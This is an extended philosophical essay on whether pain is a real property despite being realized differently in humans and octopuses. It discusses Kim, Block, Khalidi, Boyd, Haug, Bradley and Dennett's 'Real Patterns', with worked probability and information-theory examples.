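A thing is hot if and only if it has whatever property causes observable thermal phenomena, such as the melting of ice. That property is molecular kinetic energy. So heat is the same property as molecular kinetic energy.

But it seems that one can give a parallel argument about concepts:

A thing is hot if and only if it falls under whatever concept explains overt thermal phenomena. That concept is the concept of molecular kinetic energy, so the concept of heat is the same as the concept of molecular kinetic energy.

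The second conclusion must be wrong, because people had the concept of heat long before anyone had heard of molecules. Unwin admits the wording is strained, but he asks why we should trust the argument about properties if we reject the one about concepts.

He finds the same fault in both by considering mercy, the quality Portia favours most in *The Merchant of Venice*. People are "Portia-favoured" if they have whatever quality Portia most favours. If being Portia-favoured were the same property as being merciful, nobody could be one without the other. But Portia might have preferred thrift, and then a merciful spendthrift would have been merciful without being Portia-favoured. So the phrase "the quality most favoured by Portia" picks out mercy but doesn't define it.

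Unwin calls a phrase a *non-canonical* designator if it picks out a property without revealing which one it is. "Whatever property causes overt thermal phenomena" is an example, and so is "the property that plays the pain role", which is how Kim reads the word "pain". A canonical designator, such as "the quality of mercy", does reveal the property. Unwin sees no sharp distinction of this kind for people or for substances like water, which is why the familiar identity of water with H₂O is a poor guide to properties.

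One way to rescue the argument about heat is to read the phrase as referring to the quality that Portia actually favours, whatever she might have preferred. "Has the quality that Portia in fact favours" then stays true of the merciful spendthrift. Unwin replies that the same device should work for concepts, so the absurd conclusion returns. He cautiously concludes that we might rule out empirical discoveries of identity for both properties and concepts, which he thinks the evidence favours, or allow them for both. Either way, he sees no sharp difference between properties and concepts on this point.

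Someone who distinguishes properties from concepts can reasonably reply that two concepts are different when a person can have one and lack the other, as Socrates had the concept of water but not that of H₂O. A stove can be hot without having any concepts, so there is no reason to apply this test to heat itself. This reply explains why the argument about concepts fails, but it doesn't give us a test for when two properties are the same. Kim would need one, because if properties were as finely divided as concepts, human pain would not be C-fibre firing either, and he would lose the identities he hoped to keep after giving up pain in general.

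Unwin has an example that makes this problem more than a technicality. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers disputed whether a body's "quantity of motion" increases with its velocity or with the square of its velocity. Newtonian physicists recognise two quantities here:

> momentum = mv
>
> kinetic energy = ½mv²

It is not clear which of them the earlier writers were talking about, and the phrase "whatever underlies quantity of motion" does not settle the question. "Whatever plays the pain role in humans" might be just as indefinite. If one group of neurons registers damage and another makes it unpleasant, a neuroscientist would have to decide whether to call one group, the other, or both together human pain.

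Putnam once distinguished properties in the traditional sense, which correspond closely to predicates, from physical magnitudes such as heat. Unwin thinks the problem may be less severe for magnitudes. Kim cites Putnam's paper and could say that by "properties" he means magnitudes. But the firing of nerve fibres is very different from the magnitudes of physics, and Kim would again have to explain why it belongs with them when pain does not.

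### Grasping the concept of pain

Someone who says that pain is only a concept presumably believes that concepts exist and that people grasp them. Grasping a concept is itself a mental state, and David asks what Kim should say about it. If it is a genuine mental state that humans and Martians can share, whatever argument shows this would presumably also show that they can share pain. If it is not a genuine mental state, then "grasps the concept of pain" also expresses a mere concept, which different physical states realize in different thinkers. We can then ask the same question about grasping *that* concept, and so on without end. David thinks that Kim has to accept this regress, and that it will always leave some concept that a physicalist has not accounted for.

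Kim's best answer is probably that the series is endless but harmless. He never denied that there is human grasping of the concept of pain, just as he never denied that there is human pain. A woman who grasps the concept is in some neural state that enables her to sort creatures into those in pain and those not, and no other cause is needed. She doesn't first need to grasp the concept of grasping the concept of pain. If she later acquires that concept too, she will be in a further neural state. Someone could acquire endlessly many such concepts, but this is as harmless as the fact that if it is raining, it is true that it is raining, true that this is true, and so on.

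Kim has a harder time explaining what it means for two thinkers to have the same concept. For jade, his answer was that they share criteria for applying the word. But on his view, our grasp of the concept of pain and a Martian's are different physical states, so if we share the concept, it can't be because we have the same mental property. He can say that both states fit one description, such as "leads the thinker to apply the word to creatures with these causes and effects". This is consistent with his answer about pain itself, but it makes the concept no more unified than pain is. Kim therefore cannot explain why pains seem to belong together by pointing to a single mental item that everyone who groups them shares.

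Kim could instead treat a concept as something abstract, and he mentions with approval Putnam's suggestion that a concept is a class of synonymous predicates. A class isn't a state of anyone's brain, so David's regress doesn't apply to it directly. But what makes predicates synonymous depends on how speakers use and understand them, so Kim would still have to explain what it is to grasp a concept.

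### What mental words are for

These difficulties arise because both sides begin by asking what a mental word picks out. Amie Thomasson, in *A Materialist Reconception of the Mind*, would begin by asking what we use the word for. She follows Huw Price, who warned against assuming that the purpose of every part of language is to track features of the world. If some mental words serve another purpose, it may be a mistake to look for a property they track and to be disappointed when there isn't one.

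She takes an example from Wilfrid Sellars. A tie salesman who says "This tie is green" will be embarrassed if the customer takes it outside and finds that it is blue. If he says "This tie looks green" instead, nobody can hold the mistake against him. On this account, we acquired the word "looks" to avoid committing ourselves to claims about the tie, not to describe an inner green item.

Belief is another case. Thomasson cites Kristin Andrews's claim that people mention beliefs and desires most often when they are explaining their own behaviour or want to show someone's behaviour in a good light. If a guest pours your wine down the sink, it helps to learn that she believed it was vinegar. That explanation makes her action look reasonable and keeps the peace, which a neuroscientist's more accurate prediction of her movements would not do. Thomasson concludes that we might have good reason to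 keep talking about beliefs even if we could predict everything people do without mentioning them. She does not assume that all mental words work this way, and suggests that they may have as little in common as the animals we call sea creatures.

On this approach, a philosopher first asks what we gain from having a word like "pain" or "belief", and whether we should keep, change or drop it. Whether the word expresses a real property is a later question, and for some words it may not matter much. Thomasson thinks Armstrong's own materialism makes better sense as a proposal of this kind, about how to speak of minds once we accept modern science, than as an analysis of what we already mean.

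A realist will object that Thomasson leaves out what the world contributes. Armstrong thought it proper to ask of any truth what makes it true, and he criticised Gilbert Ryle for not saying what makes it true that someone has a disposition. Thomasson thinks Armstrong missed that Ryle was not treating such talk as descriptive. But the objection has some force in her own examples. The guest's excuse works only if she really believed that the wine was vinegar. If she knew what it was, the same words would be a lie, and the difference between the two cases lies in the guest, not in what her host uses the word "belief" to do. The salesman can hedge by saying that the tie looks green, but it is also a fact about him that it looks green to him and not to the customer.

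Thomasson can accept all of this. She allows that we can start from how people use a word and eventually come to speak of the relevant facts or properties. For example, she thinks we may move from "The tie seems green" to "There is an appearance of a green tie", which turns a verb into a noun. The same step would take us from "The octopus is in pain" to "The octopus has the property of being in pain". But if this step is enough to give us a property, we are back with the abundant view, and Kim can say that he was asking about something else.

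How far Thomasson's approach helps with pain depends on who is using the word. J. J. C. Smart attributed to Wittgenstein the idea that a person who says "I am in pain" is performing a sophisticated sort of wince. A wince is neither true nor false, so nothing has to make it true. But a vet who says that an octopus is in pain is using the word to decide what to do, and she will decide badly if octopuses differ from the animals she trained on. For her, "pain" is a tracking word, as "phlogiston" was for chemists. Thomasson uses "phlogiston" as an example of a word that failed to serve its function, and chemists discovered this by studying combustion, not the use of the word.

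## Usefulness in science as the mark of a real property

A vet who uses the word "pain" needs it to help her predict, for example, what will calm an injured octopus and whether it will stop eating. Many philosophers of science would take a concept that helps us predict and explain to pick out something real. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Cognitive Kinds*, traces this idea to two nineteenth-century writers, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that scientists classify things to state general truths about them, so they should go by whichever resemblances reveal such truths. A botanist who sorts plants by family can say a good deal about a new specimen once she knows its family, but she could say almost nothing about it if she sorted plants by the day she picked them.

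For concepts like pain, we can state the proposal as follows:

A concept picks out a real property if and only if it meets two conditions. The first, Induction, is that what we learn about some of the things it groups gives us reason to expect the same of the others, including those that a finer classification would separate from them. The second, Explanation, is that we can explain some things better by citing the group than by citing the finer groups.

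The finer groups matter because Kim already accepts human pain and octopus pain as real properties. If we could learn everything about pain just as well by studying each separately, the general concept of pain would only save us some words.

Block repeats Putnam's example of an explanation that finer groups would miss. A round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. We can explain this by the shapes and rigidity of the peg and the hole, and the same explanation holds for metal, glass and wood. A physicist who knew the position of every particle could work out that a particular metal peg would not fit, but she would need a new calculation for a glass one. Her description would also cover cases where the peg crumbles or the board splits. Block warns that the explanation is mostly geometry, so the example is not a good model for psychology, where we have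 to discover what the members of a group have in common.

### Evidence or definition?

The proposal can mean two things. Usefulness might be evidence that a concept picks out a real property, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Or it might be part of the definition, so that being a real property means being useful to science in this way.

Khalidi takes a category's usefulness as evidence that it corresponds to something in the causal structure of the world. He distinguishes a kind, which is something in the world, from a category, which is our concept of a kind. We have access to kinds only through our categories, so we can't compare the two directly, but we can find out how well a category helps us to generalise, explain and predict. The inference from usefulness is fallible, and Khalidi notes that scientists often drop the categories they started with.

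Suppose that for a century all the jade sold in some town was jadeite, so the merchants' predictions about jade kept succeeding. If usefulness is evidence that a property is real, the merchants had good evidence that misled them. If usefulness is what makes a property real, and it means success so far, then jade was a real property in that town until the first piece of nephrite arrived, which is absurd. Anyone who defines real properties by their usefulness must therefore mean how useful a grouping would be to investigators who had all the evidence. That definition also covers properties that nobody ever discovers.

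After this amendment, the two readings may count the same properties as real, but they still differ on why those properties are real. We naturally say that "gold" is a useful category because gold is a real kind. If being a real kind is just being useful, this explains nothing. I think this is a good reason to prefer the evidential reading, but we still need to say what usefulness is evidence *of*. Khalidi says it is evidence of stable connections between causes and effects. He takes no side on whether kinds are universals or collections of things.

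The philosopher Richard Boyd combined parts of both readings. Haug (2011), in *Natural Properties and the Special Sciences*, quotes his "accommodation thesis" that a property's naturalness consists in a fit between how we classify things and causal structures that exist independently of us. On this thesis, usefulness helps determine only whether a property is *natural*. Haug points out that what it is for something to have the property can still be independent of us. Similarly, a stone's hardness doesn't depend on jewellers, although whether it is a good gemstone does. On this combined view, the question is whether pain is a natural property, since on the abundant view it is trivially a property of some sort.

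### How far a finding carries

A small calculation shows that projectibility comes in many degrees, although Kim's argument makes it look all or nothing, with emeralds having it and jade lacking it.

Suppose researchers want to know whether sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans and in octopuses. Different physical states realize pain in the two species. Before any experiments, the researchers put the chance of the effect at 1/2 in each species. Let *s* be the probability that the same cause determines the result in both, so that the effect occurs in both or in neither. With probability 1 − *s*, the two results are independent, each with a chance of 1/2.

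The researchers then find the effect in humans. This doesn't change *s*, because the effect was equally likely in humans whether or not a common cause was at work. The chance that it also occurs in octopuses is now:

> P(octopuses, given humans) = (s × 1) + ((1 − s) × ½) = s + (1 − s)/2

If they had found no effect in humans, the chance for octopuses would have fallen to (1 − *s*)/2.

| Value of s | Chance for octopuses if humans show the effect | Chance for octopuses if humans do not |
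|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The human experiments are no guide to octopuses when *s* is 0, which is how Kim views jadeite and nephrite, but they are a very good guide when *s* is 0.8, even though the realizers still differ. Kim is right that a larger sample of the same sort doesn't help. If *s* is 0.2, a million more human subjects would make us surer about humans but leave the chance for octopuses at 0.6. But "pain" is completely unprojectible for this effect only if *s* is exactly 0, and realizers can differ without *s* being 0.

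Block doubts that *s* would be 0 even in cases that seem to favour Kim. He considers two sleeping drugs, secobarbital and diazepam, which differ chemically and cause sleep in different ways. If secobarbital turned out to cause cancer, we would have much better evidence about other samples of secobarbital than about diazepam. But we would have slight reason to worry about diazepam too, because artificially induced sleep could conceivably be the cause of the cancer, in which case both drugs would cause it. Similarly, Block says that whatever makes the two kinds of jade, jadeite and nephrite, look alike might also give them other similarities, though probably not deep ones.

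Researchers could estimate *s* without first deciding what pain is. They would test both species for many possible effects of pain, each with a prior chance of about 1/2. The results for the two species should agree in a proportion s + (1 − s)/2 of the tests, so *s* would be near 0.8 if they agreed in 18 tests out of 20, and near 0.2 if they agreed in 12. Using a single value is a simplification, because *s* could be high for anxiety and low for the effects of morphine.

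### Thinking teacups

In Walt Disney's films, teacups think and talk, which real teacups don't have enough structure to do. Block uses this example to introduce his Disney Principle, that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. The limits may be loose for a simple device. One can build an "and" gate, which gives an output only when both of its inputs are on, from electronic parts or from cats, mice and cheese. But there may be very few ways to make something as complicated as a thinking being.

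Block can only guess what the limits are. He suggests that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think, since it would be too shapeless to support the necessary organisation. He also suggests that a thinker may have to work in one of the two ways described by the main theories of the time, either by applying explicit rules, like a conventional computer program, or through a network of connections whose strengths change with use. If so, any two thinkers have at least a fair chance of sharing their basic design, whatever they are made of. But Block admits that we still do not know how tight the limits are, and so do not know how wrong Kim is.

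Similarities also arise because some process favours a certain result, regardless of how it comes about. Natural selection has produced eyes more than once. Each generation of schoolchildren learns to understand fractions, though teachers explain them in different ways. Engineers design pens from many materials, but almost no pens dissolve in ink.

Block thinks that these processes on their own produce only fairly superficial similarities. Selection might favour an eye that does the same job as ours, but it wouldn't specifically favour one with the same inner workings. Likewise, there are no deep scientific laws about pens. Deeper similarities appear when selection or design has only a few workable options. An eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information the light carries, and only some materials are transparent enough for that. So we can expect eyes that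 evolved separately to share general principles and, to a lesser extent, materials. The materials should vary more than the principles because selection acts on what an eye does. Block takes this to explain why there is multiple realization.

Limits of this kind also matter because it is so hard to tell what selection has favoured. Block considers the fact that pain is distracting. It is easy to invent an evolutionary story on which it should be, since a distracted animal is more likely to deal with the source of the injury. It is almost as easy to invent one on which it shouldn't, since a woman running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to concentrate on the bear, and people shift their legs to relieve discomfort without paying attention to it.

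Many features of human pain may be by-products that selection never favoured. The Disney Principle also applies to these. If every workable way of building an animal that feels pain also makes it distractible, then octopuses in pain will be distractible too, whether or not this helped them. In the calculation, *s* can be high either because both species faced the same problem or because there are few solutions to it, and it will be highest when both are true.

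### What Block concedes to Kim

Block accepts that many findings about human pain will not carry over to other kinds of mind. In the Second World War, pilots of unpressurised aircraft reported toothache in flight. American military dentists found that the expansion of the sinuses at altitude somehow revived the pain of earlier dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Natural selection can't have favoured this, because our ancestors did not fly. Similarly, some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek. The brain areas for the hand and the cheek happen to be next to each other, and signals from the cheek spread into the unused hand area. An octopus, whose brain is arranged differently, would probably show neither effect.

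Block calls effects like these *realization properties*, and contrasts them with *D properties*, which result from selection, learning or design within the limits set by nature. His best example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Suppose you eat an unfamiliar fruit and like it. The more similar another fruit looks, the more likely you are to try it. Shepard found that this likelihood falls exponentially as the fruits become less similar. If it halves with one step of dissimilarity, it falls to about a quarter with two steps and an eighth with three. The same type of curve fitted data from pigeons responding to colours and people learning Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build this pattern into it. Block would expect to find the pattern in the next evolved creature we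 study, and even in an artificial creature with general intelligence.

This finding is good evidence against Kim's general argument because it extends across very different nervous systems. But it is not typical of psychology. As Shepard stressed, one could largely work out the law by thought alone, whereas psychologists usually have to do experiments.

Block thinks that perception is both multiply realizable and a scientific kind, which Kim denied. But he agrees with Kim that there is probably no science of all *possible* perception, since all possible perceivers may have nothing in common except that they fall under the concept. He also thinks that Kim and Fodor were both wrong to ask simply whether something is a kind, because the answer will usually be "Yes and no, to various degrees". Perception is very much a kind for predicting how creatures generalise from one stimulus to another,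 but much less of one for predicting where an amputee will feel a touch.

The same applies to the long disjunction of perception's physical realizers, which is true of exactly the creatures that perceive. Kim argued that if the disjunction is not a kind, neither is the mental property. Block replies that both are kinds to the same degree, because limits on how to build a perceiver make the realizers more alike than Kim and Fodor assumed.

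Near the end of the paper, Block raises a doubt that also applies to the proposal about usefulness. We can project quite well from examined pens to other pens because designers have brought certain features together, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything. A pen marks paper because it has a point and releases ink. Kim's properties are supposed to have causal powers, so projecting successfully doesn't by itself show that a concept picks out a property in his sense. It is evidence that something has brought the shared features together, but that might be a designer or a history of selection rather than the property itself.

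### Clusters

Boyd's theory of kinds tried to describe groups of this sort. On his view, a kind is a *property cluster*, a set of features that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. He called such clusters homeostatic, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. No single feature has to be present in every member. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger, and we can still predict a great deal about it.

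Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, uses clusters to answer Block's question to Kim about what all pains have in common. Kim answered that they fall under the same concept. Pober finds this insufficient, because we can still ask what makes them all fall under it. He proposes that human pain and pain in general are both kinds, just as a species and its genus can both be kinds. In human pain, a common neural mechanism holds the cluster together. Pain in general is a looser cluster whose features have different mechanisms in different species. Pober thinks groups with a common mechanism have "pride of place" because they are more likely to support new discoveries, but he does not think they are the only kinds.

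This arrangement lets Kim keep his local reductions without giving up pain as a property. It also fits the calculation, since *s* should be near 1 between two humans and lower between a human and an octopus. But we need a justification for treating the human and octopus clusters as one. If guarding a wound and learning to avoid its cause go together in humans for one reason and in octopuses for an unrelated reason, we seem to have two clusters that happen to contain the same features. Block's account provides the justification. Both species have to avoid repeated injury, and if there are only a few ways to do this, the same features will occur together in both for similar reasons.

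Khalidi finds a strict reading of Boyd's theory too demanding. The features of a kind may have no single mechanism behind them, and they need not be in a steady state, because independent causes can repeatedly produce the same combination. He prefers to think of kinds as "nodes in causal networks", which are properties, or sets of properties, with systematic causal connections to many others. Pain might be a node with damage among its causes and guarding, learning and perhaps anxiety among its effects. The connections can be loose, and they can depend on a thing's relations to its surroundings as well as on what is inside it.

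Pain qualifies as a real property more easily on Khalidi's account, but one can draw a similar diagram for any functional definition by writing the concept in the middle and adding an arrow for each cause and effect that the definition mentions. Such a diagram shows only how we use a word. The node represents a discovery only if it also has arrows for causes or effects that are not part of the definition.

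### Empty laws

Critics of functionalism have long made a similar complaint about its laws. Suppose we define pain as the property that causes wincing. Then the law that pain causes wincing becomes:

> The property that causes wincing causes wincing.

We learn nothing about animals from a law that is true by definition. Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, points out that adding qualifications doesn't help. If we say that pain causes wincing unless the creature wants to hide its feelings, and include that exception in the definition of pain, the new law is as empty as the old one.

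Bradley replies with a method that he takes from Rudolf Carnap. One divides the law into a factual part and a part that is true by definition:

The factual part is that there is a property that causes wincing, and the definitional part is that if there is such a property, then pain causes wincing.

We know the second part as soon as we understand the word. But we have to investigate the world to find out whether the first part is true, so the original law is not empty after all. Bradley compares this to the term "dark energy". In his simplified history, physicists introduced the term for whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up, and they couldn't tell from the definition alone whether any such thing existed.

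According to Bradley, even the simple explanation "she winced because she was in pain" is informative. It implies that she was in a state of a kind that regularly causes wincing, which rules out a mad scientist controlling her muscles from outside and a freak firing of her nerves. He adds that the explanation looks trivial partly because the example is so simple, since real functional definitions mention many causes and effects.

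This adequately defends functional laws, but it doesn't show that the woman and the octopus share a property, because a different property may make the factual part true in each. Bradley himself says that defining a word this way leaves open whether it picks out a property in the sparse sense.

His remark about complex definitions is more useful here. Suppose we define pain as a state that damage causes and that makes a creature both guard its wound and learn to avoid what hurt it. It is then true by definition that creatures in pain guard their wounds, but not that an animal that guards its wounds will also learn to avoid what hurt it. An animal might guard its wounds without learning to avoid what hurt it, or do both because of two unconnected states. If zoologists see that a newly discovered species guards its wounds, and from this correctly predict that it will also learn avoidance, they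 have learned something from the concept of pain even though both features belong to the definition.

Pober relies on something like this when he argues that functional kinds are more than groupings in name only. He borrows the example of "superlunary objects", which are things farther from the Earth than the Moon. We learn nothing else about an object from knowing that it is superlunary, but we learn several things from knowing that something is a belief, because the role of a belief has several parts. The parts of a definition have to predict one another, though. If we defined a "glarb" as anything superlunary, round and more than a thousand years old, we would know three things about every glarb, but only because we had put them in the definition.

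To test this generalisation fairly, researchers have to decide in advance which features they will use to identify pain. If they identify it by wound-guarding, a species that guards its wounds but never learns to avoid injury is a counterexample. If they respond that such a species was never in pain, they make the generalisation true by definition.

### A fact about us?

Kim could accept all this and still deny that there is a property of pain, because he never objected to useful concepts. In a passage that Pober quotes from *Mind in a Physical World*, Kim says a concept such as "sleep-inducing" may serve important needs by grouping properties that "share features of interest to us". He thought the same of mental concepts. On this view, their usefulness reflects a human limitation, since we can't keep track of all the realizers and need a shorter way to talk about them.

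Some of Kim's opponents have come close to agreeing with him. Lenny Clapp considered a weaker form of antireductionism, on which an ideal scientist could in principle replace every mental predicate with a very long physical one, but the physical predicates are too complicated for us to use in practice. Haug objects that this leaves nothing to argue about, since Kim never denied that people find mental concepts practically indispensable. The disagreement is about *why* we need them, and Kim is right if the only reason is our limited memory.

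Haug's further reason is that a good explanation leaves out irrelevant causal powers, as in the example of the machine sorting red tomatoes. A piece of gold conducts electricity and heat, shines, and stretches without breaking, all mainly because of a cloud of free electrons in the metal. If we explain why a gold wire completes a circuit by citing the complete physical state behind all these features, we include everything that makes gold shine, which is irrelevant. We mention only what matters to the current if we cite the wire's conductivity instead.

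Haug argues that pain is similar. Some of the fibres involved in human pain are coated in myelin, a fatty insulating layer. The physical state that realizes pain in these fibres therefore also realizes the property of having myelinated neurons firing, which interests neurophysiologists for other reasons. Some of that state's powers have nothing to do with why someone in pain moans. The argument doesn't rely on multiple realization, so it would work even if pain had only one realizer in the universe.

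One might reply that Haug has picked too large a physical state, and that a smaller one would contain only what is relevant to pain. He answers that physical parts often produce several features together, so we can't remove the parts responsible for one feature without losing others. This seems right for gold, where the same electrons carry current and produce the shine. It is less certain for pain, because neuroscientists have not identified the complete state that realizes it.

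Haug thinks that a property is natural only relative to the aims of some science, and that psychologists and physicists have different aims. But he holds, as Khalidi does, that our interests only select among causal structures that already exist. Someone may choose to ask why the octopus is guarding its arm, but she doesn't choose which of the octopus's features make a difference to the answer.

We can test this by imagining a scientist with unlimited memory and computing power. She doesn't need abbreviations, so on Kim's view she shouldn't need the concept of pain. She could predict every movement of the woman and the octopus from their physical states. But if we asked her which differences between the two would not have affected whether they guarded their wounds, she would have to set aside the irrelevant powers and keep those that matter. She would then be sorting creatures much as we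 do with the word "pain".

She would also find that *s* has some value for each effect of pain. She could discover that the results for humans and octopuses agree in 18 cases out of 20, or in only 10, and neither result would depend on how much she could remember. This is how the usefulness that the proposal requires differs from mere convenience. A librarian finds it convenient to group authors whose names begin with S, but reading one of them doesn't help her predict what the next will be like.

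## Is usefulness relative to an observer?

Even a scientist with unlimited memory has to decide what to predict, and how accurately, before she can find out which groupings help. If a concept picks out a real property because the concept is useful, and concepts are useful only to someone with particular aims, then whether pain is a real property seems to depend on the aims of the person asking.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, faced the same worry about beliefs. He compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists use to predict how things move. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, is just as abstract and just as precisely defined, but only the centre of gravity helps to describe real forces. Dennett wanted to say that beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are, so he needed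 an account of the difference between the two points that didn't depend on anyone's taste.

### Five black bars

Dennett printed six frames of dots, each with ten rows of ninety. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, beginning and ending with black, so a frame without noise shows five black bars. He then added random noise. About 1% of the dots have the wrong colour in the cleanest frame, 25% in two others, and 50% in the last. Nobody can see any bars in the last frame, although the same program printed it.

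To make the idea of a pattern precise, Dennett asks how many bits, or yes-or-no answers, it would take to send a frame. The sender can always go through it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. If the frame contains bars, she can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. His criterion is that a pattern in data is real if the data has a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

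Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits. At 1% noise there are nine exceptions, which cost 90 bits. But at 10% the ninety exceptions cost 900 bits, so a simple list saves nothing even though the bars are plain to see. The sender can do better if she and the receiver number all the possible ways of choosing ninety dots out of 900, because she then has to send only one number. With the best code of this sort, the noise costs about

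> 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and *p* is the fraction of dots with the wrong colour. Describing the bars adds a small fixed cost, which the table leaves out.

| Wrong dots | Simple list of exceptions | Best code | Saving with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits | 827 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits | 478 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits | 170 bits |
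| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits | 0 bits |

At 50% the pattern has gone, because knowing that a dot ought to be black is no help in guessing its colour.

Savings like these are very unlikely to occur by chance. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁸⁰ descriptions shorter than 880 bits, so fewer than one frame in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. By this criterion, nearly all possible frames contain almost no pattern.

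Whether anyone notices a pattern depends on the observer. We see the bars because our eyes are good at detecting edges. If someone wrote out a noisy frame as a string of symbols, each standing for four dots, we would probably not see the pattern, since the groups of four would not line up with the bars. Creatures with other senses might see patterns we miss. But the short description exists in every case, so Dennett can say the pattern was there all along.

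The choice of language has a limited effect on how long a description must be. Someone could name a frame "Fred" and send it in a single word, but Dennett answers that the naming system would have to cover every possible frame, and the names would then be as long as the dot-by-dot descriptions. Speakers of a language with odd basic words, such as "gleb", can send a dictionary first and then use our words. The dictionary stays the same length however much data follows, so it makes up a smaller share of the message as the data grow.

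### The intentional stance

If you throw a brick at someone, she will probably duck. You can predict this by supposing that she sees the brick and does not want it to hit her. Dennett calls this strategy the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as something that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. In principle, one could make the same prediction from physics by following the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from her eyes to her muscles, but nobody could finish the calculation.

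Dennett also applies the intentional stance to a world with no hidden parts. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the whole grid with certainty. Some shapes move across the grid, and one can in principle assemble them into a computer that plays chess. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. An observer who realised that the grid was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without working out the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

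The shortcut would still exist for an observer who did not need it, such as the scientist with unlimited memory. Predicting with the shortcut is riskier than predicting from the rule, because the program may play badly or a stray shape may drift in and break the machine.

Kim also wanted properties to have causal powers. Dennett replies with the example of a restaurant sign saying "Free Lunch", which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. The sign's colour and lettering matter much less. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. Block's example of pens shows that this does not hold in general, but the restaurant's owner can test her own case. If changing the words alters the crowd and changing the lettering doesn't, she has good evidence that what people believe about lunch makes the difference.

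### Two interpretations of Ella

Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot in a frame with 33% noise. Jones relies on the bars and allows for being wrong a third of the time. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bars are mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on them, with much less work.

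By Dennett's criterion, both patterns can be real. Jones needs about 823 bits per frame to encode his errors and Brown needs about 258, so Brown's description is shorter if his extra rule takes fewer than about 565 bits to state. But Brown's pattern refines the bars, so its success is no reason to deny that the bars are there.

Dennett's harder case concerns a woman called Ella. Jones and Brown attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her, and both predict her behaviour well. They usually agree, but sometimes they disagree about small things, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, and they could disagree about whether she will take her own life. Each is right in some of these disputes, and nothing in the record shows either of them how to improve. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Even a failure over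 something so grave need not refute an interpretation, because each man expected some errors. (An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for instance if Jones has to invent ever stranger beliefs to explain away its failures.)

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett's claim is stronger, because he holds that rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, which the two scales never do.

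As Dennett presents him, Fodor would reply that there is a further fact in Ella's brain. Fodor thought beliefs were something like sentences written there in a "language of thought". Her behaviour would be the noisy effect of an orderly inner process, just as the noisy frames came from a program that specified perfect bars. If Jones and Brown could read the sentences, they would know which of them was right.

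Dennett answers that a tidy pattern need not come from a tidy process. He printed another set of frames by scattering black dots most densely around five points along each row. He then placed a small window, three dots high, at random on the frame and changed all the dots in it to the majority colour. After many repetitions, fairly sharp bars appeared, though the process had started with no sharp edges. Putting our thoughts into words may have a similar effect, because words are separate and definite even if the brain states behind them are not. Our success in predicting one another therefore does not show that Fodor is right about the brain, though he may be, and beliefs can be real patterns even if he is wrong.

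A different reply uses Dennett's own criterion. Suppose that Jones and Brown each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about Ella. They agree on 900, of which 855 are correct, and each is right on 50 of the other 100, so each has 905 successes. Someone who consults both men will not have more successes, but she will know when to be confident and when a prediction is no better than chance. She can then record what Ella does in about 358 bits, compared with 453 for someone who consults only one of them. In a long enough record, this saving will exceed the bits needed to state the second interpretation. Combining the interpretations therefore gives a better description of Ella than either man's, and it includes the fact that some of her choices are unpredictable on the evidence the two men have.

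One can take this further. According to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, there is a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a series as well as anything based on the series alone could. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that there is only one such model, apart from differences that have zero probability of mattering. The model groups together past histories that have the same implications:

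> Two histories belong to one state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

An endless row of Dennett's bars would repeat a cycle of ten black dots and ten white dots. The only information from the past that helps to predict the next dot is the row's current position in that cycle, so there are twenty states, one for each position. There are still twenty whether 1% or 25% of the dots are wrong, so the grouping does not depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. At 50% there is only one state, because the past dots do not help to predict the next one.

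This does not settle Ella's case. A model that predicted a person as well as possible would be far too big to use, so Jones and Brown have to use smaller ones that make mistakes. The proof doesn't rule out two equally good small models that attribute different beliefs to her. *The Bactra Review* leaves open what the result means for Dennett. Still, if both men are predicting the same behaviour from the same evidence, the result seems to imply that there is a fact about which of their distinctions matter to the best possible prediction, even if neither man can discover it.

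An observer must still choose what to predict. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore consider a similar puzzle in physics, where one can describe a fluid by overall quantities such as temperature and pressure, or by how its density varies from place to place. They argue that an observer first chooses which quantities to measure, and the fluid's behaviour then determines the coarsest grouping of its states that predicts those quantities as well as possible. Different choices lead to different groupings, which can coexist because they predict different quantities.

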